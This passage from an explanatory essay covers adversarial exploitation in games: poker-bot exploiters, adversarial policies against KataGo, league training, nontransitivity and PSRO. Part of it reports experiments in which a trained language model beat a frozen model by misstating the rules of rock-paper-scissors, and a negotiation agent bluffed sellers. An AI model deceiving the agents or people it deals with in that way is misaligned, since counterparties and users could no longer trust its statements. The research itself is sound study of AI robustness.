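In 2016 the best programs for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, were very evenly matched. In that year's computer poker competition, Slumbot, which finished second, lost an average of 0.012 big blinds a hand to the winner. (A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.) Act1, which finished third, lost 0.017 big blinds a hand to the other two.

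Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested such programs against an exploiter they called local best response. At the start of a hand, it considers every pair of cards that the opponent could hold equally likely. Whenever the opponent acts, it looks up how often the opponent's program would act that way with each possible pair and updates the probabilities. If the program would raise four times in five with two aces and one time in five with a particular weak hand, a raise makes the aces four times as likely as that hand. The exploiter then picks the bet that would earn most if nobody bet again afterwards. This is a crude way to play poker, but it was enough:

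| Player | Average loss per hand to local best response, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| Act1 (2016) | 3.3 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 4.0 |
| Hyperborean (2014) | 4.8 |
| Hyperborean (2013) | 5.1 |

A player who folds every hand loses one big blind half the time and half a big blind the other half, an average of 0.75 big blinds a hand. All four programs lost more than that to this exploiter. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable, so their head-to-head result was a poor guide to how much an exploiter could win from each. Lisý and Bowling couldn't test the competition's winner, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

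Most of the loss came from the programs playing different hands as if they were the same. The full game is too large to solve, so their designers solved a smaller version that groups similar hands together and allows only a few bet sizes. When Lisý and Bowling limited the exploiter to four actions (fold, call, bet the size of the pot and bet everything), it still won between 2.6 and 4.0 big blinds a hand. The designers had almost certainly included those bets in the smaller game, so the programs weren't losing to unfamiliar bets.

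Another program kept every hand distinct but planned for only those four actions. The exploiter lost to this program when restricted to the same four actions, but won 2.4 big blinds a hand when it could choose from 56 bet sizes. Each program had a good strategy for its simplified game and lost money where the real game differed.

Unlike the program's rivals in the competition, the exploiter could look up what the program would do with any hand. Against opponents without that access, the programs' results had differed by a few hundredths of a big blind.

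### A Go program that loses to bad players

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control the most territory. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, or self-play.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network to predict replies when planning ahead. An untrained network would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so they started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

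Wang and colleagues' first adversary lured KataGo, playing without search, into ending the game by passing while it was behind under the scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained another adversary against the patched program.

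This adversary drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. The adversary won over 95% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. For most of each game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply just one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

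The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats strong humans, but the adversary plays Go so badly that even human amateurs can beat it. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern because it shows that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo and hasn't just become a stronger player.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with two extra stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He avoided fights and built solid territory. This was a good result even for Shin, who is a much stronger player than the researcher.

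KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised against it and used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. For about three years the weaknesses did KataGo almost no harm, because its opponents were trying to play good Go and KataGo was better at that.

### Patches and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. One of the others alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, so that KataGo practised against increasingly experienced attackers. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type,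 a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness.

| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such practice (May 2024) | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
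| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks all relied on rings and differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's network had to learn them more or less one by one.

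After nine rounds of training, the defender beat all eight of the attackers it had trained against. The defences also made new attacks harder, since the new ring attack in the table won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions. But it took less than 5% of the defender's computing power to find an attack that won 81% of games when the defender examined fewer positions. In the nine-round procedure, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

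Losing to an exploiter therefore leads to change when the developer is paying attention, but the change may protect only against that attack. The people who lost money to the laboratory money pumps may have learned a similarly narrow lesson.

The trick has since spread among players. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost 0–3 to the Go program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the remark without any games to support it, but his claim agrees with what Tseng and colleagues found.

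### Training with exploiters in the league

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness. A program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions it evaluates wrongly. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead.

The best-known example is AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II that reached the top human rank in 2019. DeepMind trained it in a "league" with three kinds of agent, adding frozen copies of each agent to a growing pool of opponents for the others.

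- Main agents were the ones that DeepMind wanted to be strong. They played against themselves and the whole pool, and met the opponents that gave them most trouble more often.
- Main exploiters played against the main agents, to find flaws in their current strategies. An exploiter could do this with a plan that would fail against most players, such as staking everything on an early attack.
- League exploiters played against the whole pool, and looked for strategies that nobody in it could handle.

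DeepMind regularly reset exploiters to their starting point, a network that imitated human players. Otherwise, further training would have turned them into good all-round players that stopped finding new flaws. Main agents had to learn to beat the exploiters without forgetting how to beat other opponents. A program that plays only its latest self may forget how to beat its older versions.

The league is a larger version of the imaginary bettor that Dragonevskiy used in training. It protects its main agents only from the kinds of attack its exploiters find. Tseng and colleagues think such methods might find and remove the ring attack in Go, but they didn't test any.

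### What exploiting exposes

Exploiting an opponent is risky if the opponent can adapt. In the rock-paper-scissors example, always throwing paper earns £0.30 a round from the rock-lover, but an opponent who notices can throw scissors and win £1 a round. A cautious exploiter could throw paper in a tenth of rounds and choose at random in the rest. On average, it would earn £0.03 a round from the rock-lover and lose at most £0.10 a round to any opponent.

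In more complicated games the compromise can be much better than this. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) studied exploiters that assume an opponent follows its observed habits only part of the time and otherwise plays as well as it can. Against an opponent that called too many bets, one such strategy kept 46% of the possible gain at 6% of the risk. But an exploiter that had to learn its opponents' habits over 800 hands and keep the risk low gained an average of 0.21 a hand, compared with 1.17 for a full best response that knew each opponent's strategy in advance. The learning exploiter made a reliable profit from 13 of 24 opponents.

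Freezing the victim removes this risk, which makes exploitation look easier than it would be against an opponent that learns. But many AI systems are also fixed while people use them. Thousands of users share the same version of a language model, and an exploiter can practise on it until the developer changes it.

### Small models that learned to beat larger ones

An exploiter needs very little training if its victim is predictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had six recent language models play a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. The prizes were unequal, but a player still benefits from being unpredictable. An opponent that recorded half of a model's answers and chose the best reply to them earned between 16% and 56% more on the remaining answers than it would have against perfect play. When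 the models could use a tool that makes random choices, the opponent's extra earnings fell to 14% or less against all six and disappeared against Claude Haiku 5.5.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a language model to exploit another in conversation. Their game, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds. In each round, two players divide ten coins, and each holds a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If their requests total more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

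The players do best over many rounds by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever has the winning hand. That player gets 100 and the other nothing, and since the hands vary, each averages about 50 a round. If both always ask for ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 a round.

Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, set it to use little reasoning, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to earn as much as possible against it. The small model did badly at first, but it began to win after about 50 training steps, and its lead kept growing. It won partly by misstating the rules. For example, when it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepted this, using its written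 reasoning for arithmetic without considering whether the other player might be lying.

The same method worked on GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, although Piche and colleagues ran the experiment only once. It took about 56 hours on a single graphics processor and cost $300 in fees. The small model was rewarded only for earning coins, with no instruction to look for weaknesses, and its victim kept making the same mistake.

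### Reciprocity as a defence

Piche and colleagues also trained models to reciprocate, meaning that they cooperate with a player who cooperates and retaliate against one who doesn't. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a player becomes more likely to repeat a move that turned out better for it than average. The amount by which the move did better is called its advantage. When two models learned this way by playing each other, both became greedy. Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment, which gives a player's move in round t the credit

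Aₜ + βγBₜ × Σₖ₌₁ᵗ⁻¹ γᵗ⁻ᵏAₖ,

where A is the player's own advantage, B is the other player's, γ is slightly below 1, so that recent rounds count most, and β sets the strength of the effect. If the player has done well in recent rounds, the sum is positive and it learns to favour moves that help the other player. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and it learns to favour moves that hurt the other player.

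These were the average earnings per round when trained models met in Trust-and-Split:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Always cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocating and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocating and always cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Reciprocating and reciprocating | 41.6 | 41.6 |

A greedy player took most of the earnings from a model that always cooperated, but gained little extra from one that reciprocated. Piche and colleagues then froze the reciprocating models and trained new attackers against them, as they had done against GPT-OSS. The attackers failed to exploit these models and learned to cooperate instead.

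A player with the losing hand can grab half the coins by asking for ten, which earns it 5 instead of nothing and reduces the other player's payoff by 50. If the other player does the same when the hands are next reversed, the grabber loses 50. An attacker trained to win as many coins as possible therefore learns to stop grabbing.

The defence is imperfect. Two of the eight models trained to reciprocate in this game became greedy instead, and the group as a whole took somewhat more than its share from models that always cooperated. All three attempts to train a model from another family, Olmo 3, ended in garbled output. Telling an untrained model to reciprocate worked in a simpler game but wasn't reliable in Trust-and-Split. When models trained against a pool of earlier versions, as in AlphaStar's league, but without the extra credit for reciprocity, every model became greedy.

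Reciprocity also works only if an agent will meet the same counterparty again and can find out afterwards if that counterparty cheated. Trust-and-Split meets both conditions, but a shopping agent that deals once with an unknown seller may meet neither.

### Negotiators trained on profit

An opponent can also learn to win by becoming better at the game in general. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from a seller that ran on a frozen copy of the same model. Its reward was

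(budget − price paid) / |budget − seller's cost|.

With a budget of $50 and a seller's cost of $30, a price of $35 scores 0.75. Failing to agree scores 0, and offering more than the budget scores −1.

Before training, the model tended to open close to its budget, and it offered more than its budget in about 10% of test negotiations. It soon learned to open very low. Sellers walked away for a while, and it then learned to concede a little and to argue. In one test, the list price was $70 and the buyer's budget was $56. The untrained model opened at $50 and ended up offering all $56. The trained model opened at $10, told the seller "I can go no higher", and bought the product for $30.

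| Buyer | Score against the kind of seller used in training | Score against a GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 30-billion-parameter model | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Same model, untrained | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (a trillion parameters) | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The trained buyer scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other buyers, and more than twice as high as Kimi K2 Thinking, a model over thirty times its size. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, which the trained buyer had not faced before, both its score and GPT-5.4's score as a buyer roughly halved, so it kept its lead. The trained buyer had learned to exploit a habit that many language models share, conceding too much to reach a deal, so its strategy works on sellers in general. The adversary that beat KataGo, by contrast, was nearly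 useless against opponents without KataGo's weakness.

But a profit-trained agent can be exploited in turn. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller against three frozen copies of a buyer that had learned to bargain for profit. The copies had a large, a medium and a small budget. The seller didn't know which was which and had too few messages to bargain fully with all three. Every buyer's opening bid was between 25% and 30% of the list price, so the bids revealed little about the budgets. Untrained frontier models tended to settle on whichever buyer had made the highest early bid. The trained seller learned to test several buyers first. By the end of training, 97% of its deals were with the richest buyer, and its average profit per deal had risen from about 5% to 68% of the gap between its cost and the list price.

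### Mistakes and incoherence

These exploiters found weaknesses that ordinary opponents rarely or never test. Such a weakness need not be incoherence, because a coherent player can be very exploitable. Someone who is sure that her opponent will throw scissors should always throw rock. Her preferences and credences can satisfy every axiom, and she will still lose every round to an opponent who throws paper. Conversely, someone with circular preferences among pizza slices can choose each shape at random with equal probability, and nobody can exploit him at rock-paper-scissors.

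The poker programs were closer to the first case. They followed nearly perfect strategies for a simplified game but erred by treating it as the real one. The bargaining models that conceded too easily or went over their budgets lacked skill.

KataGo is a harder case because whether its estimates conflicted depends on what its search examined. A player whose estimates are coherent over time can't be 99% sure of winning while expecting that estimate to collapse. If KataGo's search examined the capturing move and judged the next position lost, but KataGo still rated the current one a near-certain win, two of its estimates disagreed. If the search never examined that move, or also misjudged the position after it, KataGo had a false belief rather than conflicting estimates.

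Both would count as incoherence under the laws of probability, which require certainty about logical truths, including whether a ring of stones can escape under the rules of Go. Every Go player is incoherent by that standard, so it can't distinguish KataGo from its rivals. The weaker standard that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed is more useful here. A version of KataGo that never learned would fail it, because the ring attack could keep beating it forever.

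GPT-OSS came closest to holding two contradictory views at once. Its instructions gave the rules of rock-paper-scissors, but it agreed to a division of coins that made sense only if those rules were reversed. This could be what Armendt calls a divided mind, or the model might have believed the other player's lie about the rules. Researchers could tell these apart by pausing the game just after the lie and asking the model which hand wins. If it answered that rock beats scissors, the division it accepted would contradict its own belief.

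None of the exploiters won by leading a victim through a cycle of preferences. They couldn't have done so in Go or poker, because the rules fix what each outcome is worth to the players. They might have found such cycles in the bargaining games, but their rewards didn't depend on what kind of flaw they used, and a false claim or a low opening offer was enough.

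## What do adversaries select for when no strategy beats all others?

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, and those amateurs lose to KataGo. Games that allow cycles like this are called nontransitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example.

A nontransitive game differs from cyclic preferences because its cycle comes from the rules. Mr. S. preferred each job to the next in a circle, so his preferences conflicted. Two people playing rock-paper-scissors can both prefer a win to a tie and a tie to a loss. A player who expects rock will throw paper, and one who expects paper will throw scissors, but neither prefers paper to rock for its own sake. Both players can satisfy every axiom of expected-utility theory.

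Nontransitive games complicate the prediction that competition will make agents coherent. If one way of playing beat all the others, players who used anything else would keep losing until they switched or dropped out, but when every way of playing loses to some other, competition may never settle on one.

### Separating skill from circles

Most games reward skill and also contain cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows how to split a table of results into a part that skill explains and a part that it doesn't. In one of its examples, a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning, won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network, which suggests moves. The policy version won all of its games against a program called Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version.

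Subtracting 0.5 from each win rate turns an even match into a zero. A program's rating is then the average of its row, including the zero for playing itself. (The paper usually splits the logarithm of the odds, but plain win rates work in the same way.)

| | Against value version | Against policy version | Against Zen | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value version | 0 | +0.200 | −0.100 | +0.033 |
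| Policy version | −0.200 | 0 | +0.500 | +0.100 |
| Zen | +0.100 | −0.500 | 0 | −0.133 |

The gap between two ratings is the result expected from skill alone. By that measure the value version should lose to the policy version by 0.067, but it won by 0.200, which leaves 0.267 unexplained. The same calculation leaves 0.267 in the policy version's favour against Zen, and 0.267 in Zen's favour against the value version. So the leftover part works like rock-paper-scissors, with each program beating the next by the same margin, which is larger than any of the gaps in skill.

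Elo ratings, used in chess and Go, keep only the skill part. They predicted that the value version would win 41% of its games against the policy version and 58% against Zen. In two of the three pairings, the predicted favourite lost more games than it won.

A rating also depends on which other agents are in the tournament. If three copies of the policy version entered instead of one, the value version's average would rise to 0.100 and the policy version's would fall to 0.060, reversing their order even though neither had changed.

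Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that the split works for any two-player game in which both sides have the same options and one wins what the other loses:

result of v against w = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w),

where f is a skill rating and c is the cyclic part. Averaged over all opponents, c is zero for every strategy, so whatever a strategy gains from it against some opponents it gives back to others. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that only one such split exists if every strategy counts equally, and applies the idea to the preference data that developers use to train language models.

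### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy have this shape. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of cycles at that level of skill, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The top is narrow because the best players win mainly through skill. The middle is wide because average players have many different styles, each good against some and bad against others. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone.

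Part of the evidence in "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" is a proof that long circles of strategies exist, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In a game with enough moves, players can use their opening moves to tell each other which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a list agreed in advance. The list can produce any pattern of results, including one long circle. This method gives a circle of 47 strategies in tic-tac-toe and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in Go. But nobody plays like this, so the proof doesn't show that circles matter among real opponents.

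Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine games. For most of them, they generated about a thousand players using standard search programs that looked ahead by different amounts, including some that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into layers. The top layer contains the players in an equilibrium mix, meaning one that no player in the pool can beat on average. They removed those players, found a new equilibrium among the rest to get the next layer, and repeated this until no players were left. A layer with one player means that this player beats or ties everyone below it, while a large layer means that none of its players beats all the others. In all nine games, the largest layers were in the middle of the ranking.

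Human players show a similar pattern. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, studied over a billion games from two online chess servers and found most circles at middling ratings, where most of the players are. They suggest that the circles make it hard for these players to improve, though there may be more circles at these ratings because more players bring more styles. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, looked only at strong players. Among chess players who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. StarCraft tournaments were mostly transitive too, but less so than chess.

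The evidence is limited because eight of the nine games were small, such as tic-tac-toe and Go on a 3×3 board. The players for the ninth, StarCraft II, came from the AlphaStar league, where each new agent had trained to beat the earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this training partly produced the shape. The search programs also hadn't trained to beat any particular opponent, so the samples could miss circles that only a dedicated exploiter would find. KataGo's defeat revealed one such circle, which connects a superhuman program with players far below it.

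Some games don't have this narrow top. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide the same number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The layers of this game keep growing towards the top, because a strong player has to be ready to use every arrangement of the troops. A simplified poker game has a similar shape. Sealed bids and simultaneous price-setting resemble Blotto more than chess in this respect, so the narrow top may be a poor guide to markets.

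### Populations that go round in circles

Biologists and economists often model selection with replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Suppose that half of a population always throws rock, 30% always throw paper and 20% always throw scissors, the same proportions as the rock-lover's throws in the previous section. Paper again earns 0.3 a round, while rock loses 0.1 and scissors 0.2. If each share is multiplied by one plus its earnings in every generation, the population changes like this:

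| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 45% | 39% | 16% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 13% | 63% | 24% |
| 7 | 7% | 21% | 72% |

Paper spreads by beating rock until little rock is left, and then scissors spreads by beating paper. By generation 7, rock has begun to recover. The swings get wider because the shares change in jumps. When the shares change smoothly, the population returns to its starting point and repeats the same cycle forever. No shape wins permanently, and the players never look for each other's weaknesses.

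A program that learns only by playing its latest version can cycle in the same way. Balduzzi and colleagues explain that this kind of self-play assumes that a new version that beats the last one also beats all earlier ones. This is true in transitive games. In a nontransitive game, the program can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, which is why AlphaStar's league kept old versions as opponents.

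### Keeping the old rivals

Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed a more systematic remedy in 2017, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The method keeps every strategy it has found. In each step it works out the equilibrium mix of the current collection, trains a best response to that mix and adds the result to the collection. Starting from rock, it goes as follows:

| Step | Collection | Equilibrium mix | Best response to the mix |
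|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third of each | Nothing does better than a tie |

Self-play would also go from rock to paper to scissors, but it would then train against scissors alone, return to rock and start again. PSRO stops because it still has rock and paper in its collection when it reaches scissors. In any game of this kind with finitely many strategies, each winning reply PSRO finds is a strategy its collection lacked, so the process has to end, and it ends at an equilibrium. In a large game, the best responses are only approximate and the number of strategies is enormous, so in practice PSRO gets closer to an equilibrium without reaching one.

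Balduzzi and colleagues compared versions of PSRO with self-play in a Blotto game with ten coins and three areas. All of them beat the last agent that self-play produced. But all the self-play agents, judged as a group, did slightly better than ordinary PSRO. Much of the benefit in this game therefore seems to come from keeping old agents.

The most successful version trained each useful agent only against opponents that it already beat or tied. Training agents against the opponents that beat them tends to make them all alike. For example, a rock player that learns to beat paper becomes more like scissors. If each agent builds on its strengths instead, the collection covers more of the game, though its members may be narrow specialists that the right opponent can easily beat.

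The number of rivals a program needs depends on how cyclic the game is, meaning how much its strategies beat one another in loops. Czarnecki and colleagues ran a simple learning process in which a new strategy that beat the current population on average replaced its oldest member. Small populations kept cycling, but above a critical size the process reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment. A population of one was enough in a purely transitive game, and no population size was enough in a purely cyclic one.

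Researchers have begun to use these methods with language models. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write each best response as a readable program, so people can see what the new strategy does. *PopuLoRA* (2026) compares a single language model that sets its own reasoning problems to a population of models that learn from one another. The single model drifted towards trivial problems, and its answers shrank to about 250 tokens (word fragments). The population's answers grew to about 1,000 tokens as its problems became more complex, though answer length is only a rough sign of difficulty.

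### The Red Queen

Red-queen dynamics are continual change in which rivals adapt to one another and none gains a lasting lead. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen brought the idea into evolutionary theory in 1973. He had found that, within a group of related species, old species were about as likely to die out as new ones, and he suggested that this was because a species' competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving too.

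Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested such an arms race with programs that a language model wrote. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. A warrior can scatter fatal instructions through the memory, copy itself to many places or search for its enemies before attacking. At each moment the surviving warriors split a fixed number of points, so a warrior that crashes its only rival halfway through a battle gets three-quarters of the total.

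The experiment began with a warrior written by a person. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly modified candidate programs until one did well against that warrior. In each later round, it had to produce a warrior that did well in a battle with all the earlier ones. To stop the search from settling on one idea too early, the researchers kept the best candidate for each combination of two traits: how much memory it used and how many copies of itself it ran at once. They repeated the process from 96 different starting warriors.

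The paper also reports a simpler method, which evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 fixed human-written warriors. Together the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of these targets, but each one beat or tied only 27.9% on average, so they were specialists, like the adversary that beat KataGo.

When the opponents kept changing, the winners became more general. Kumar and colleagues tested them against 317 human-written warriors, and the average share that a new warrior beat or tied rose from round to round. One of the best beat 80% and tied another 4%. The average rose even when each new warrior faced only the previous champion. But when warriors faced up to ten earlier champions instead of one, the number of three-way circles among them fell by 77%.

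Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in behavior but not in code. Kumar and colleagues compare this with the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The convergence was weak, appeared only in the average over many runs, and would have taken an exponentially growing number of rounds to complete.

This contest is tamer than Van Valen's because old champions never changed, whereas a species' rivals evolve along with it. Each new warrior was also a smaller share of the growing set of opponents, so the task changed less each round. And each round's search started with all the earlier champions, which made useful old tricks hard to lose even when the only opponent was the latest champion. The experiment shows that a growing set of past opponents favours generalists. It is weaker evidence about a market in which every participant keeps changing.

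### Language models that adapt

In Core War the language model changed the programs between battles, but language models can also adapt during a game. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) had models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programmed opponents, and compared them with people who had played the same game. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Choosing at random averages 200 points per game against any opponent, while predicting every move would score 900. The leading models tracked their opponents in more sophisticated ways than people did, which the paper gives as the reason for the gap in their scores.

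Models weren't always good at exploiting predictable opponents. *Position* (2024) describes open-source models that played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always threw rock. They threw the three shapes about equally often, so nobody could exploit them, but they also gained no advantage from their opponent's predictability.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to natural selection. It put models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into seven evolutionary tournaments with classic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Matches had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, so they averaged 10, 4 or 1.3 rounds. A Bayesian algorithm, which starts with probabilities and updates them on new evidence, did well throughout. This is weak evidence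 in favour of coherent beliefs, since the algorithm may have succeeded because it adapted, not because its probabilities summed to 1.

Adapting to rivals doesn't always mean exploiting them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents wrote programs that their opponents could read, and revised them between rounds. Agents with a cooperative goal earned only moderately less against self-interested opponents, because they spent much of their effort on countermeasures. Results also varied by pairing. *CATArena* (2025) describes a poker-playing agent that had won 10 games while its best rival won 35. The agent then read the leading programs' code and replaced its fixed strategy with one that kept statistics on each opponent.

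### Which agents last

The warriors and the tournaments suggest that agents last by handling many kinds of opponents or by adapting to the ones they meet. Which works better depends on how many weak players are left. Suppose that 60% of a population always throws rock, 20% picks each of the three shapes with equal probability, and 20% adapts by throwing paper against anyone who always throws rock and picking randomly, like the second group, against everyone else. Under the same growth rule as before, always-rock falls to 17% after three generations and the adapters rise to 63%. The random players stay at 20% because they break even against everyone.

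Once the rock players are gone, the adapters have nobody left to beat. If studying opponents lowers an adapter's payoff by even 0.01 a round, the mixers do better as soon as always-rock falls below 1% of the population. Adapters keep their advantage only if weak players keep arriving. In games with more hidden weaknesses than rock-paper-scissors, a fixed player also risks having one found, as happened to KataGo.

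An expected-utility maximizer could be any of these three players, depending on her beliefs. The player from the previous section, who was sure her opponents would throw scissors, always throws rock. A player with no idea what is coming may as well mix. A player who updates her beliefs as she watches her opponents is an adapter. All three can have the same fixed utilities, and the one who dies out does so because her belief is wrong and never changes.

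Selection also does not always remove incoherence. Suppose an adapter has credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 that her opponent will throw rock, paper and scissors, which sum to 1.2. By her credences, paper earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a round, and rock and scissors each lose 0.1, so she throws paper. Dividing her credences by 1.2 would make them coherent, but it would shrink all three payoffs in the same proportion, so she would still throw paper. She would do exactly as well against every opponent as an adapter with the rescaled credences, so competition at rock-paper-scissors could not favour the coherent adapter.

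## Do adversaries punish incoherence or predictability?

The adapter whose credences summed to 1.2 did as well as a coherent one because her opponents faced only the shape she threw, not the credences behind it. Perhaps an exploiter needs only to foresee what its victim will do, even if the victim is consistent. Even the department head made his money by knowing which offer Mr. S. would accept next. If so, a perfectly coherent agent could lose heavily, and an incoherent one that nobody can predict might be safe.

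### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same moment. If the coins match, the evader pays the matcher £1, and otherwise the matcher pays the evader £1. An evader who always shows heads loses £1 every round to a matcher who foresees it. A matcher who predicts correctly 60% of the time still earns 0.6 − 0.4 = £0.20 a round on average.

If the evader tosses her coin and shows whatever comes up, the matcher wins half the rounds whatever he does, so she loses nothing on average. She can even announce her method, because to exploit it the matcher would have to know how the next toss will land.

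Expected-utility theory permits her to toss the coin but never requires it. Let q be her credence that the matcher will show heads. Showing heads is worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q to her, and showing tails is worth 2q − 1. If she shows heads with probability h, the mix is worth

h(1 − 2q) + (1 − h)(2q − 1) = (2h − 1)(1 − 2q).

When q is ½, this is zero for every h, so she values always showing heads as much as tossing. For any other q, she values one side more than the other and more than every mix. No expected-utility maximizer strictly prefers a mix to all of the options in it, because a mix is worth a weighted average of what those options are worth, which can't exceed the best of them. An evader who has no idea what the matcher will do and always chooses heads when indifferent breaks no axiom, but she loses every round to a matcher who has noticed the habit.

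After a few losses she might raise her credence that he will show heads and switch to tails, but a matcher who can follow her reasoning will switch too. Her credence about his coin should therefore depend on which side she is about to show, and decision theorists disagree about how to use such a credence.

### Paying a dollar for an empty box

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a way to make money from this disagreement. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

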